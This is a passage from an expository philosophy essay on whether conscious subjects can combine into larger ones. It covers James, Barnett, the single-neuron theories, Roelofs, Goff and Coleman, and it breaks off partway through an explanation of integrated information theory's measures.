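If the second premise means that the parts don't share experiences, it is plausible, since nothing suggests that a neuron feels whatever its neighbour feels. If it means that they don't share information, it is false, since neurons signal to one another. If it means that no subject has the parts' experiences together, James is assuming what he has to prove, because his opponent believes that the woman has her neurons' experiences together.

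The third premise is a truism if "unaware" means that there is no joint experience. If it means that there is no shared experience, the premise needs an argument, because the woman might have joint experiences that no neuron in her has. The premise also has some appeal if "unaware" means that the parts share no information. Two people who have never communicated are the clearest example of separate minds, and James's remarks about cut nerves suggest that physical connection matters. But neurons do communicate, so this version of the premise doesn't apply to them.

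James therefore needs a further principle, that a group can have experiences together only if one of its members does. His general claim that a sum is never anything more than its units, except in its effects on something outside, would supply it, because there would then be no group to have the experiences. But *How to Combine Experiential Subjects* points out that James rejects the combination of subjects because he rejects all real combination. Anyone who believes in brains and computer chips as well as atoms has already given up that general claim, or needs some special reason to keep it for minds.

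The example of the twelve men still has some force, because it is hard to see what more the men could do to form one subject. If they whisper to one another until every man knows every word, there will be twelve thoughts of the whole sentence, one in each head, but still no thirteenth thought that belongs to the group. Sharing information lets more of the parts experience the whole, but it isn't obvious why it should ever produce a single experience that they all share.

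### What the argument leaves standing

Even if James is right, his conclusion applies only to the whole. The twelve men in his example are conscious throughout, and his argument gives no reason to deny that the woman's neurons or the computer's silicon atoms have experiences. James remarked that if single-celled animals are conscious, we should say, by analogy, that brain cells are too.

James's argument doesn't show that a whole with conscious parts must be unconscious, so it doesn't support an anti-nesting principle, though people sometimes use it as if it did. James allowed for a hundred-and-first feeling, and he insisted in a footnote that higher states of mind emerge when the right conditions occur together in the brain. He denied only that a higher state is the same thing as many lower states. The twelve-men example also leaves room for Rosenberg and Brüntrup's view that small subjects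 sustain a human mind without composing it.

### Replies from Collins, Kant and James himself

Collins rejected the assumption that a whole can have only the properties its parts have. He argued that the particles of a rose can together produce a scent that none can produce alone, and that a round body can have parts that aren't round. Clarke answered that the scent is an effect on whoever smells the rose, not something in the rose, and that roundness is nothing new because it is only the shapes of the parts put together. Collins was right that a whole can have powers its parts lack, as a chip can do long division though no single transistor can. But this doesn't resolve the difficulty about consciousness. An engineer can explain how the transistors do long division, while nobody can yet give a similar explanation of how many experiences make one.

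Kant's reply is more cautious. He says that a thought containing many ideas has a collective unity, and that concepts alone don't rule out many substances producing this unity together, just as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. The claim that only a single substance could produce it isn't true by definition, and experience can't establish it either. Whenever the woman thinks, she represents herself as one "I", but she might do so whether or not the thing that thinks has parts. Kant doesn't conclude that a composite thing can think, or explain how it could, but he does show that the principle James later needed requires a defence.

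Another reply starts from ordinary experience. The woman sees the book and hears the birds together, though neither experience is aware of the other. So experiences can belong to one subject without being aware of one another, and James was wrong to treat a hundred feelings as if each were a little person who ought to know the rest. I think this reply answers the case of the hundred feelings but not that of the twelve men, because each man's thought already has an owner. To extend it to the men, a defender of combination has to say that the same experience can belong both to a man and to the group, or find some relation that joins the experiences of different subjects, such as the "phenomenal bonding" that some panpsychists propose.

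James would have resisted even the first half of this reply, since he denied that a state of mind has parts. He said that lemonade has a new taste that resembles both lemon and sugar, rather than tasting of lemon plus sugar. That may be true of lemonade, but it is less convincing for the book and the birds, because the woman can stop listening to the birds and the book will look much the same.

In *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), James gave up the argument. He recalled once treating awareness of the whole alphabet as a twenty-seventh fact, not as the sum of twenty-six awarenesses of single letters. He had since come to think it likely that human minds belong to some wider consciousness, and he admired the German physicist Gustav Fechner, who believed that the earth has a soul. James filled hundreds of sheets with notes trying to see how several consciousnesses could also be one, but he failed.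 Encouraged by the French philosopher Henri Bergson, he then decided to "give up the logic, fairly, squarely, and irrevocably".

A critic can fairly say that this concedes the point, since James did not find a false premise. If accepting combination means abandoning logic, most people will reject combination. But his reasons bear on the image of feelings shut in their own skins. He now held that our concepts cut experience into separate items, whereas in experience itself each moment runs into the next, and the centre of attention fades into a margin with no clear edge. This seems right about one person's experience, but it doesn't show that the experiences of two subjects ever run into each other, which is what his opponents in 1890 needed to show.

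### Barnett on pairs of people

James's argument assumes that the parts are themselves subjects. The philosopher David Barnett, in *You are Simple*, tries to extend the objection to every composite thing, whatever its parts are like. He starts from the claim, which he expects everyone to accept, that no pair of people can itself be conscious. If two friends pinch their arms at the same moment, each feels a pain, but the pair feels nothing. Barnett rejects several explanations for this, even in combination. One is that a pair has too few parts, and others are that its parts are of the wrong kind or can't stand in the right relations. Another is that a pair is a mere collection, which exists as long as its members do, and not a structure, which exists only while they are suitably arranged. He concludes that pairs are not conscious because they are not simple, which means that a conscious being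 has no parts.

Barnett changes one feature at a time and asks whether the idea of a conscious whole becomes any less absurd. Adding people doesn't help, because he finds it absurd that everyone on earth might be in agony while the population as a whole was in bliss. To change the relations between the people, he imagines shrinking two of them and training them to do the jobs of Paul McCartney's left and right hemispheres. When somebody pinches McCartney's arm, the two exchange signals and his mouth says "Stop that!" Barnett allows that McCartney might survive as a conscious being, but still finds it absurd that the pair in his skull might be a conscious being.

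In a later case, surgeons separate all the neurons of a brain and keep each in its own container, miles from the others, with radio links to preserve the signals. On Mondays the neurons rest, and a person does the work of each one. Barnett thinks that nobody would take the scattered system for a subject on Mondays, and that there is no more reason to take it for one on Tuesdays, when the neurons return. Finally, he imagines goggles that reveal McCartney's ordinary, undivided body as a cloud of particles separated by empty space, much like the night sky. He thinks the idea that this cloud could taste French fries is no more plausible than the idea that a galaxy could.

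These cases may reveal more about our imagination than about consciousness. Barnett himself says that they all depend on whether we are made to think of the thing as composite. In an earlier paper, *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, Barnett (2008) argued only that our naive conception of a conscious being requires it to be simple. He added that a strong argument against simplicity would then be a strong argument for dismissing several famous intuitions, including Hilary Putnam's that a swarm of bees couldn't be conscious and Ned Block's that a nation imitating a brain couldn't be. Materialists will say we have such an argument, because a person's mental states vary so closely with her brain states. Barnett replies that if our heads turned out to contain little men whose activities matched our mental states just as closely, we still wouldn't believe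 that we were systems of little men. But people who had known about the little men all their lives might well believe it.

Not everyone shares these intuitions either. Many people find Schwitzgebel's sea creature with detachable tentacles a plausible subject. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* discusses a stranger case, in which researchers scatter a participant's neurons and replay their firing without the usual connections between them. It finds that several neurobiological theories, without further assumptions, imply that the participant remains conscious. One might take this as a reason to revise the theories, but it does show that nobody can treat it as common ground that scattered neurons are unconscious.

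Other answers accept that pairs of people are never conscious, but explain this without claiming that conscious beings have no parts. A materialist can deny that two people compose a third thing, a pair, that could be conscious or unconscious. The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen denies that most composite objects exist but accepts living organisms, partly because he believes that thinking requires a single thinker and cannot be done by many things jointly. Barnett could ask why an organism's parts compose something when two people do not, and an answer would have to say under what conditions things compose a whole.

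A materialist can also adopt an anti-nesting principle called maximality. Under this principle, if two friends are conscious, the pair they form is not. The philosopher Theodore Sider, whom Trenton Merricks quotes in *Maximality and Consciousness*, compares consciousness to being a rock. A boulder contains many chunks that match smaller rocks atom for atom, but the chunks are not rocks because they don't have the right borders. Maximality explains why the pair isn't conscious only if we already know that the friends are. The principle would also hold if the pair were conscious and the friends were not.

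Barnett's sharpest point concerns Putnam, who combined his ban on conscious parts with the view that it doesn't matter what a system's parts are like so long as they are organised in the right way. By the ban, a system of people isn't conscious, however it is organised. If the people are replaced with neurons that do the same jobs, and the change of parts makes no difference, the new system isn't conscious either. Since this applies to any organisation, no system is conscious. Barnett thinks Putnam should have accepted this conclusion. Putnam could instead have said that it does matter whether the parts are conscious, but he would then have had to explain why.

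If Barnett is right, the woman is not her body, her brain, a neuron or even an atom, since all of these have parts. She must be an elementary particle or something immaterial, and Barnett sets the particle aside. The desktop computer could not be a subject on his view either. But he grants that a conscious thing with no parts might come into existence whenever particles are suitably arranged, and his argument does not rule out this happening when a computer is switched on.

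### Single neurons as the only subjects

Another way to accept James's argument is to look for a part that already receives everything it needs to. James considered one candidate, a "pontifical" cell in the brain. Every brain cell would have its own private consciousness, and one central cell, on which all the others acted, would have the consciousness that the person calls hers. Only physical influences would have to combine. James objected that no brain cell appears to have this special position, and that a cell is no more a genuine unit than a brain is, since it consists of molecules, which consist of atoms.

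Around 2000 Jonathan Edwards, a biomedical scientist at University College London, and Steven Sevush, of the University of Miami, independently revived the idea that individual cells are conscious, but without one special cell that holds the person's consciousness. Edwards argued in *Is Consciousness Only a Property of Individual Cells?* (2005) that colour, shape, sound and touch occur together in one experience. Signals are separate as they pass between neurons, but a single cell can bring many of them together, so he concluded that the experience must belong to a cell. Since it is unlikely that only one cell is conscious, he thought every neuron probably has a version of the person's consciousness, or at least some form of sentience.

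Edwards and Somov (2023) add biological detail in *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons*. A neuron receives signals from about 10,000 others, at synapses (junctions between nerve cells) along its branching dendrites. They follow James in holding that signals are unified only if they have a joint effect on something. An electromagnetic field shared by the whole brain isn't enough. When two people embrace, the electrical potentials on the two sides of one brain are no more unified than those on the same side of their two brains. Something has to sense the pattern, as an aerial does, and they can find nothing larger than a dendritic tree that could.

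Sevush (2005), in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*, likewise links mind to brain at the level of the single neuron. He proposes that a neuron's experience corresponds to a spatial pattern of electrical activity in part of its dendrites. In his view, most neurons, including those in the rear sensory areas of the cortex, would have only simple experiences, while some would have more complex ones. A group of neurons firing in time with one another would express the pattern on a larger scale and so influence behaviour. Sevush argues that we observe the output of "a chorus of minds", even though a person appears to have only one.

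On this view, the woman with the red book is strictly a colony of cells, not a subject, and perhaps thousands or millions of those cells each have an experience of being her. People usually object that it doesn't feel like that. Edwards and Somov answer that it wouldn't, because no neuron is aware of another neuron's experience and the brain has no means of representing how many experiencers it contains. This is a good answer, because each cell would have the same sense of being a single subject, so the woman's having that sense can't show whether there is one subject or a million.

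Her reports are harder to accommodate. Edwards and Somov compare the brain to 160,000 marines who have each learnt when to raise a white banner. When an officer asks who the president is, the raised banners form a picture of his face. The comparison is meant to explain why a varied answer takes a team. But it also implies that when the woman says she sees a book and hears birds, no single cell produces that sentence, and the match between her words and what any cell experiences depends on how the cells are organised. Her words are then weaker evidence for a rich experience in a single cell than Edwards and Somov need, because the rich, unified experience they set out to explain is the one people describe.

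It is also unclear whether a neuron has the capacity for such an experience. Ten thousand inputs is a lot, but many of them may simply add up to determine whether the cell fires. Edwards and Somov reply that if the pattern of inputs doesn't matter, the signals have no combined meaning anywhere. Someone who thinks that meaning depends on the whole network will not be troubled by this. *Apical amplification* uses the same kind of cell biology to support a less radical view, in which processes inside certain pyramidal neurons provide the basis for perception in a network. Evidence that single cells do sophisticated processing is therefore compatible with each brain having only one subject.

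In the lecture *Why neither brains nor computers can be conscious, but cells might be*, Edwards (2006) extended the conclusion to machines. A logic gate in an ordinary chip has only a few inputs, too few for a rich experience by the standard he applies to neurons, and the whole computer would be no more a subject than the whole brain. This standard determines how much a subject could take in at once, but it doesn't explain why taking in a great deal should involve feeling anything. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* raises this objection to Sevush's theory and several others, including theories that involve the whole brain.

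Edwards and Sevush avoid James's first objection to the pontifical cell, because they don't need any cell to be special, but his other objection still applies. The synapses on a dendritic tree are in different places, and the potential at each is a separate event. Edwards and Somov suggest that an indivisible physical process in the dendrites, possibly a kind of sound wave, responds to all the potentials at once. They admit that the details remain uncertain, and Edwards said in 2005 that his arguments might well prove flawed. Without such a process, they need another reason why a pattern spread over thousands of synapses can be one experience when a pattern spread over thousands of neurons can't.

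## The view that subjects combine into larger subjects

Edwards and Sevush kept James's demand that one thing must receive all the signals, so they located the subject in the woman's cells rather than in the woman. Defenders of combination think the woman and her cells can all be subjects. On their view, if her neurons have experiences, she may have those same experiences, and her consciousness is nothing over and above theirs once the neurons are suitably related.

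The philosopher Luke Roelofs gives the most detailed defence of this view in *Combining Minds* (2015), a doctoral thesis that became a book in 2019. Roelofs distinguishes composition, which is having parts, from combination, in which facts about the parts explain the facts about the whole. If the woman's mind were a combination of her cells' minds, anyone who fully understood the cells' experiences and relations could see why she has the experiences she does. Rosenberg and Brüntrup's view doesn't count as combination, because on their view small subjects sustain the woman's mind without constituting it.

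Roelofs claims only that this is possible, not that people really consist of conscious organs or particles. The claim is also about subjects rather than experiences. The woman's experience of the red book is plausibly part of her total experience, but nobody infers from this that she contains a second subject who sees only the book.

Some philosophers who deny that subjects can combine agree that James was wrong about combination in general. Sam Coleman gives two examples of combination in *Mental Chemistry*. In a water molecule, the atoms alter one another by sharing electrons. The molecule is negative on one side and positive on the other. No single atom in it has this property, but chemists can explain it from the atoms' charges. In a lasagne, the onions become garlicky and the tomato sauce becomes oniony. These parts change one another and still survive in a whole with features of its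 own. The dispute is about whether subjects can combine in this way.

### One experience with two owners

Roelofs starts with what the thesis calls the easy case, in which only one part of a closely integrated whole is conscious. That part guides what the whole does by moving the other parts as it wants, and events elsewhere in the whole produce perceptions in it. A materialist might describe a brain in a body this way, and a dualist might say much the same about a soul. It seems natural to say that the whole person has the pain that the brain or the soul has, and this needn't mean that there are two pains.

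Roelofs draws two principles from this case. First, the same particular experience can belong to two things at once. Second, a whole has an experience that one of its parts has if that part is connected to the rest in the right way. The right connections might include unity with other experiences, exchange of information and control over behaviour. If the woman enjoys a film, her enjoyment helps to predict what she will say about it and whether she will see it again, but it predicts almost nothing about what the galaxy she is part of will do.

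A critic may answer that the body feels pain only in a derivative sense, much as a demographer might count the children of Christians as Christians whatever they believe. Roelofs replies that if we ourselves might have experiences only in that sense, an explanation of our minds can rely on it without being defective, and that if we have them literally, the principles must mean that the whole has them literally too. The easy case also starts with a part that already has a rich and unified mind. This case makes it plausible that a whole can have its part's experience, but it doesn't explain how a rich experience could be made from many simple ones.

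Many philosophers would object sooner, because experiences are supposed to be private. Roelofs replies that two things can be distinct without being separate. The woman and her brain are distinct, since she has feet and her brain does not, but they overlap. She and her neighbour don't overlap. Roelofs therefore weakens the rule that no two subjects can share an experience, so that it applies only to subjects that don't overlap.

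The weaker rule still leaves experiences a good deal of privacy, since only the woman and things that overlap with her could know her pain by having it, whereas anyone can examine a table. The rule also fits the idea that an experience depends on its subject as a wave depends on the sea, because a wave can depend on several overlapping stretches of water, though not on two separate seas.

Roelofs would say that none of James's twelve men has another man's thought, but that the group overlaps with all of them, so privacy does not stop it from having every thought. This removes one reason for saying that the group can't be conscious of the sentence. Roelofs still needs a separate account of unity to show that the group has a unified awareness of the twelve words.

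### A table, the air in a room and most of a brain

Roelofs thinks that combination has no limits for a panpsychist. The blog post *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* argues that if people are conscious because they consist of conscious matter, so are a table, the air in a room and the solar system. Matter organised like a brain could be changed in tiny steps into matter organised like a table leg, and any sharp line between the conscious and the unconscious along the way would be arbitrary. A blurred line makes sense for a property that comes down to degrees of other things, such as being a good listener, but the panpsychist says that consciousness is fundamental.

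Goff gives a related argument in *There is No Combination Problem*. On the common-sense view, particles form a larger subject only when they form an organism, or perhaps its brain. But there is no exact moment when a sperm and an egg become an organism. If subjects began with organisms, there would be moments when it was neither true nor false that a subject existed. Goff finds this hard to accept because he thinks vagueness belongs to our words and not to the world.

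That leaves him with two simple answers, that particles never form larger subjects or that they always do. He rules out the first because he is conscious, assuming that the conscious thing is his brain or some other composite. So he accepts that one person's teeth, another person's toenails and the planet Venus together make up a subject.

However, a precise boundary need not be as simple as "always" or "never". A law of nature could require an exact amount of some physical quantity, and integrated information theory proposes a rule of this general kind. Goff would count such a law as less elegant than his own answer. Elegance is a fair consideration, but it is not decisive when his answer implies that a collection of teeth, toenails and Venus is conscious.

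Roelofs has another reason for thinking that a table inherits the experiences of its particles. If a whole is nothing over and above its parts, there is nothing else to have or lack their fundamental properties. So we should expect the whole to have any fundamental property that its parts have, unless this leads to a contradiction. A heap of round balls need not be round, but this is no counterexample, because roundness depends on how *all* of a thing is arranged and so isn't fundamental. Electric charge is a harder case, since a positive and a negative part can make a neutral whole. Roelofs suggests that the whole still has both charges, and that "neutral" describes only their net effect.

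Roelofs calls part of this argument unsatisfying and the motivation behind it "rough and sketchy", which seems right. The argument shifts the burden of proof more than it shows how a table could have an experience. But a panpsychist who says experience is as basic as mass still has to explain why the particles' mass should carry over to the table when their experience does not.

According to Roelofs, a person differs from a table in the structure of their experience, not in having experience at all. The blog post sets out two rules from the 2019 book. Under the unconditional rule, a whole shares every experience of every part, but only in the sense that there is something it is like to have it. Under the conditional rule, a whole shares an experience *together with its role in thought and action* only to the extent that the part that has it is connected to the rest. The connections must let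 the experience respond to what happens elsewhere in the whole and help control and coordinate it.

The woman can attend to the red of the book, remember it, compare it with the green of a tree and decide to turn the page. The table can do none of this. Its experiences, if it has any, are not joined in one view of anything and don't guide what it does. Roelofs therefore thinks that people who ask whether fish are conscious want to know whether fish have the kind of consciousness that matters to us, so the panpsychist's easy "yes" doesn't answer their question.

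The unconditional rule implies, more oddly, that the whole made up of the woman and the air around her shares her experience of the book. So does the galaxy, although her experience guides hardly any of its behaviour. In an earlier draft, *How to Combine Experiential Subjects*, Roelofs finds a similar multiplication of subjects within the brain. The woman could lose any one neuron and still love, enjoy art and write philosophy. If being inside a larger subject doesn't remove consciousness, then all of her brain except neuron A is a subject, and so is all of it except neuron B. Billions of subjects would be reading the same book, and she could hardly be sure which of them she was.

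This profusion of subjects is much easier to believe if they share experiences. Without sharing, each nearly complete brain would need its own experience of the book. A woman who weighs 60 kilograms has a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but her total weight is still 60 kilograms because it already includes her brain. Roelofs thinks overlapping subjects work the same way. They are different ways of dividing up the same experience, so counting more of them doesn't add any experience to the world. Whether it adds to the number of beings whose interests count is a separate question.

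It remains unclear what it would be like to be the air in the room. Roelofs proposes that to imagine being a whole, we should imagine having all its parts' experiences at once, in a single act. But doing this for the air would make its experiences seem united when they are not. Roelofs suggests that experience without unity is hard for us to imagine because anything we imagine becomes part of our own united minds. If so, imagination cannot help us check whether the table and the air have any experience at all.

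### A relation between subjects

The unconditional rule puts the experiences in the whole but doesn't unite them. Goff suggested that some relation, which he called *phenomenal bonding*, might unite them. When subjects stand in this relation, they make up a further subject without the need for an additional law.

Goff wrote in 2009 that he could find no principled reason to rule out a relation that combines subjects into a larger subject, but that we cannot understand what it would be for subjects to be related in this way. He later argued that we should expect this ignorance. A person learns about her own experiences through introspection, and about how other things look and behave through her senses. She never observes two subjects from the inside and sees how they are related.

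The trouble with this defence is that we learn nothing about the bonding relation except that it would solve the problem. The philosopher Gregory Miller argued that we already have an idea of this relation, because we know what it is for experiences to be *co-conscious*, or had together. The woman knows it from seeing the book while she hears the birds. If the same relation holds between the experiences of two small subjects, it could bond those subjects into one.

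Miller's proposal makes the relation less mysterious, but every example we have of the relation comes from a single subject. The book and the birds are together *for the woman*. A critic can say that being together just means having one owner, in which case the relation presupposes the larger subject and can't explain it. Miller needs the experiences to have one owner because they are together. Introspection doesn't seem to settle which explains the other.

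Roelofs tries to describe what being together adds to each experience. A cat behind a fence looks like a whole cat that continues behind the slats, though we see only strips of it. Roelofs thinks united experiences point to one another in a similar way, so the woman's experience of the red book carries some indication of the birdsong that accompanies it. If two small subjects' experiences pointed to each other like this, a whole that shared both could have them as parts of one scene. This gives "bonding" at least some content, but an indication of a sound doesn't include the sound itself, which sharing still has to supply.

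### Goff's twin who only itches

If the small subjects explain the large one, we should not be able to conceive of the small subjects, fully described, existing without the large one. Goff argued in 2009 that we can. He imagined a physical duplicate of himself in which every fundamental particle feels a slight itch. The duplicate screams and runs away when stabbed but feels no pain, and he finds his way around with his eyes but has no visual experience. Goff concluded that the existence of some subjects never logically guarantees the existence of another.

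Roelofs points out that the example proves less than this, because Goff says only that the twin lacks the ordinary experiences of an organism. The twin might still have his particles' itches, which would make him a subject. To show that subjects never combine into a larger one, Goff needs what Roelofs calls a "super-zombie", a duplicate whose particles itch while the whole feels nothing. Someone who accepts the unconditional rule will say that a super-zombie is impossible, and that it seems possible only because we forget that the whole is nothing beyond its parts.

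Another of Goff's examples, a zombie containing a single particle with all the rich experience of a human being, creates a difficulty for him. He thought such a zombie was inconceivable, because once a part has those experiences, the whole has them too. But then one subject's existence does guarantee another's. Goff could retreat to the claim that subjects never make up a subject with *different* experiences from theirs. That would still be a problem for panpsychists, who want to derive pain and colour from something much simpler, but he would have to give up the idea that subjects can't combine at all.

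The example also doesn't specify how the particles' experiences are related. Perhaps the itchy twin seems possible because we imagine the itches without any bonding between them. A defender of combination can say that if the itches were bonded, the twin would need to have a unified experience. This answer is reasonable only if we know enough about bonding to tell what follows from it. We don't yet, so the answer leaves Goff's argument inconclusive but doesn't show that subjects combine.

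Other defenders accept that the super-zombie is conceivable but say it would live in a world with different laws, and that in our world small subjects do produce larger ones. That may be true, but panpsychists who say this no longer offer the explanation they promised.

Goff proposed a similar solution in *There is No Combination Problem*. He explained combination by analogy with a party. If Bill's guests are drinking, dancing and having a good time, there is a party, and nothing else has to happen to create it. On the combination view, a person is like the party and her particles are like the guests. Goff concluded that panpsychists should reject this view, because they take the consciousness of particles to be a real feature of nature and not just a way of talking, and he thought they must say the same about the consciousness of people. Large subjects instead *emerge* from small ones by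 a law of nature, and James's objection doesn't apply, because James never denied that a hundred-and-first feeling could appear.

This avoids the combination problem but faces a serious objection. Seager asked why, if consciousness can emerge by a basic law, we shouldn't let it emerge from ordinary matter and do without conscious particles. Panpsychists can still answer him if they rely on the argument about the inner nature of matter, but not if they wanted to avoid emergence.

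### Red, Blue and the exclusion of everything else

Coleman thinks the combination of subjects is impossible, not merely unexplained. In *The Real Combination Problem*, he describes a subject as a point of view on some qualities and imagines two very simple ones. Blue experiences only an unbroken blueness, and Red only an unbroken redness. He then supposes that they combine into a third subject, Ub.

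For this to be combination, Red and Blue must survive, as the atoms do in a water molecule. If only one point of view is left, at least one of them has gone, and if only the original two are left, no larger subject has appeared. So there must be three points of view, belonging to Red, Blue and the larger subject, Ub. Ub might experience red and blue stripes, or a blend of the two colours, such as purple.

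Coleman now asks whether Red's and Blue's points of view are parts of Ub's. Red experiences only red, and Blue experiences only blue. For both points of view to be present in Ub's, he would have to experience red alone and blue alone at the same time, which is impossible. Even if he sees red and blue stripes, he sees neither colour alone. Coleman concludes that the colours have combined but the points of view have not.

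Roelofs answers that "red and nothing else" can mean two things. It might describe how the red feels, as if Red were aware of blue's absence. That feeling could disappear when Red joins with Blue, because parts can change when they combine. Or it might mean only that Red is not having any other experience. That remains true of Red, but there is no reason it should also be true of Ub. Similarly, a room without asbestos can be part of a house that has asbestos in another room.

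This seems a good answer to the argument as Coleman states it. He describes a limit on Red's experience and treats it as something Red experiences. Combination requires Ub to share what Red experiences, but not the limits on Red's experience.

A more troublesome version of the objection is that experiences affect one another, as when wine tastes better in pleasant surroundings. If red looks different beside blue, then Ub's red differs from the red that Red sees alone, and one experience can't have two different feels. Roelofs replies that the red may have the same altered feel for both subjects. Red's experience changes because it is united with Blue's, even though Red doesn't experience the blue. People are often unaware of what affects their experience, so this isn't absurd. But it is strange to suppose that a subject who has only ever experienced red could feel the effect of a colour that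 somebody else experiences. Roelofs's reply depends mostly on his account of experiences that point beyond themselves.

Coleman's second test is whether removing a part changes the whole, as taking a hydrogen atom out of a water molecule leaves something that isn't water. Suppose that Red disappears but Ub's redness stays. Ub will notice no difference, so Red's point of view wasn't contributing anything to his. A defender who believes in shared experiences can reject the supposition, because on this view Ub's redness *is* Red's redness and cannot stay unchanged when one of its owners vanishes. Coleman would call this a contribution of contents and not of a point of view. The two sides seem to disagree about whether a subject's point of view is anything more than its experiences and the way they are unified.

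Seager and Mørch suggest that Red and Blue could merge into one subject and cease to exist. Coleman compares this with melting several gold ingots into one lump. We understand the lump's mass because the ingots' masses add up. But separate points of view would have to lose their separateness to become a single one, so he thinks a merged subject would be one more case of emergence.

Entanglement is a more exact model of parts that don't survive, since entangled particles have a definite state only as a pair. In 2024 the physicists Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin used quantum states to propose how subjects might combine. If a subject corresponds to a definite quantum state, then two subjects that become entangled are replaced by one. Physically, the merging isn't arbitrary, because the equations determine the joint state. But they don't imply that a joint state has a single point of view,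 and nobody has shown that entanglement links large numbers of neurons in a working brain.

### Qualities that nobody experiences

Coleman's own solution is to keep the qualities red and blue but drop the subjects Red and Blue. He thinks fundamental particles have qualities like those we find in experience but are not subjects, and that these qualities can exist without anyone being aware of them. He compares them with the blue of the sky, which most people suppose is still there when nobody looks up. He also says that a pain can wake us, so it must exist before we are conscious of it.

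Qualities seem much easier to combine than points of view. Patches of paint make up a picture, and red and blue paint mix to make purple. Coleman calls his view neutral monism, because the basic qualities are neither minds nor matter as physicists usually conceive of it. A subject appears only when matter, such as a brain, is organised to represent its own qualities. He tentatively suggests that it does this through a thought with a gap in it, something like "this state is present: ...", and that the quality itself fills the gap.

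The pain example is weak, since nerve activity that nobody yet feels could also wake a sleeper. A larger difficulty is that Coleman, though he no longer has to combine small subjects, has to explain how awareness arises in matter that has none. Panpsychists complain that ordinary materialists can't do this. Coleman has a partial answer, because he doesn't also have to explain where the redness of red comes from, but he admits that his project depends on finding an adequate account of awareness. If someone finds one, it might apply to a computer as well as to a brain.

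### From the universe downwards

Other philosophers, whom Goff later joined, hold a view called cosmopsychism, on which the universe is the basic subject, and people and animals are subjects because of how they fit into it. They therefore don't have to explain how particles combine into a person. The view may appeal to those who think that physics describes fields spread through all of space rather than a collection of tiny separate things.

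But Miller pointed out that cosmopsychism faces the same difficulty in reverse, as a *de-combination* problem. If small subjects can't be parts of a large one, then people can't be parts of the universe's mind. The cosmopsychist has to explain how one universal point of view could contain the woman's, which is limited to a book, a tree and some birds. Coleman's argument about Red and Blue is just as much of a problem for this view. If Ub comes first, the cosmopsychist has to explain how someone inside him could see only red.

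Roelofs's principles also work from whole to part. The woman and the universe could share her experience, and she could have it because the universe does. Her ignorance of everything else would be a limit on her but not on the universe. So cosmopsychism doesn't avoid the question of whether subjects can be parts of other subjects, although it may suit someone who already thinks they can and that wholes are more basic than their parts.

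### The atom, the chip and the computer

On the panpsychist version of combination, every silicon atom in the desktop computer is a subject or contains subjects. The chip and the computer both share the experiences of these subjects. Half of the chip also shares the experiences of its own atoms, and the larger object made up of the computer and the desk shares the experiences of both, so being a subject in this sense doesn't set the computer apart from anything else in the room.

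Richer consciousness would depend on how the experiences in the computer affect one another and the computer's behavior. A chip passes information between its parts and controls the screen, but this doesn't show that an atom's faint experience plays any role in the process *as an experience*, or that the atoms' experiences are united in anything like a view of the world. So panpsychists can readily answer whether the computer has any experience, but not yet whether it has the kind a person has.

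Roelofs doesn't think that being a machine settles whether something is a subject. A reader of the blog post brought up the French philosopher Raymond Ruyer, who held that the molecules in a machine may be subjects but the machine is not, because its parts affect one another only superficially and step by step. Roelofs doubted that this makes machines fundamentally different from organisms, since chemical signals in a brain also pass from one place to the next.

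A materialist who accepts combination would instead conclude that the atom has no experiences, and that the chip and the computer have some only if they are organised in the right way. If a program gave one chip a rich experience that guided the rest of the machine, the easy case would apply, and the chip and the computer would both have that experience. There would be two subjects, one inside the other, but no more experience than if there were only one subject.

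## The view that only the most integrated system is a subject

If subjects combine as Roelofs describes, the head of a woman reading a book may contain billions of overlapping subjects, all reading the same book. Under integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, only the most integrated of any overlapping systems can be a subject. The theory includes a procedure for finding that system.

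### Axioms about experience

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from experience rather than the brain, and list as axioms the properties they think every conceivable experience has.

- *Existence*: there is an experience.
- *Intrinsicality*: it exists for itself, not for an outside observer.
- *Information*: it is this specific experience and not another.
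- *Integration*: it is one whole, which does not reduce to separate experiences.
- *Exclusion*: it is definite, with neither less nor more in it than it has.
- *Composition*: it has a structure, made up of distinctions and the relations between them.

Each axiom has a physical counterpart, called a postulate. In IIT, a thing exists physically if it has *cause-effect power*, meaning that it can affect things and be affected. A subject must have this power over itself and over a specific state, and must have it as a single whole with definite borders and an internal structure. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an "inference to a good explanation", not a proof. So someone could agree that every experience is unified and still doubt that their formula measures that unity.

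### How strongly a system affects itself

The procedure applies to a network of units, such as switches that are either on or off. An investigator puts the network into each of its possible states and records how often each state comes next. Three switches have eight possible states, so the results fill a table of 64 probabilities. To test only some of the switches, the investigator holds the others in their present state as background.

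Imagine two switches, A and B. At every step, A copies B's last state and B copies A's. Both are on now, so both will certainly be on at the next step. If all four present states were equally likely, the chance that both would be on next would be only one in four. The *effect information* depends on both of these probabilities:

effect information = p(next state | present state) × log₂ [p(next state | present state) ÷ p(next state)]

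For the two switches, this is 1 × log₂ (1 ÷ 0.25) = 2. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an "ibit", short for intrinsic bit.

The first factor in the formula lowers the score when the outcome is uncertain. If each switch copied correctly only nine times in ten, the probability that both would stay on would be 0.81, and the effect information would fall to about 1.37 ibits. Adding to the original pair a third switch that turns on and off at random would halve the score, from 2 ibits to 1, so a bigger system doesn't automatically have more power over itself.

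*Cause information* concerns the previous step. It is the probability that a particular earlier state produced the present one, multiplied by a logarithm that measures how far that earlier state raises the probability of the present one above chance. Both switches must have been on one step earlier, so their cause information is also 2 ibits. In most networks several earlier and later states are possible, and the investigator uses the cause and the effect with the highest scores.

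### The partition that makes the least difference

Two unconnected systems can also have a high joint score, so the next step is to find out how much of the power belongs to the whole. The investigator divides the units into groups and replaces the signals between the groups with random noise, in one direction or in both. The loss on the effect side is

p(effect | present state) × log₂ [p(effect | present state) ÷ p(effect | present state, after the cut)]

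A similar formula gives the loss on the cause side, and only the smaller of the two losses counts. The investigator tries every partition and finds the one that makes the least difference. The loss at that partition is the system's integrated information, φs.

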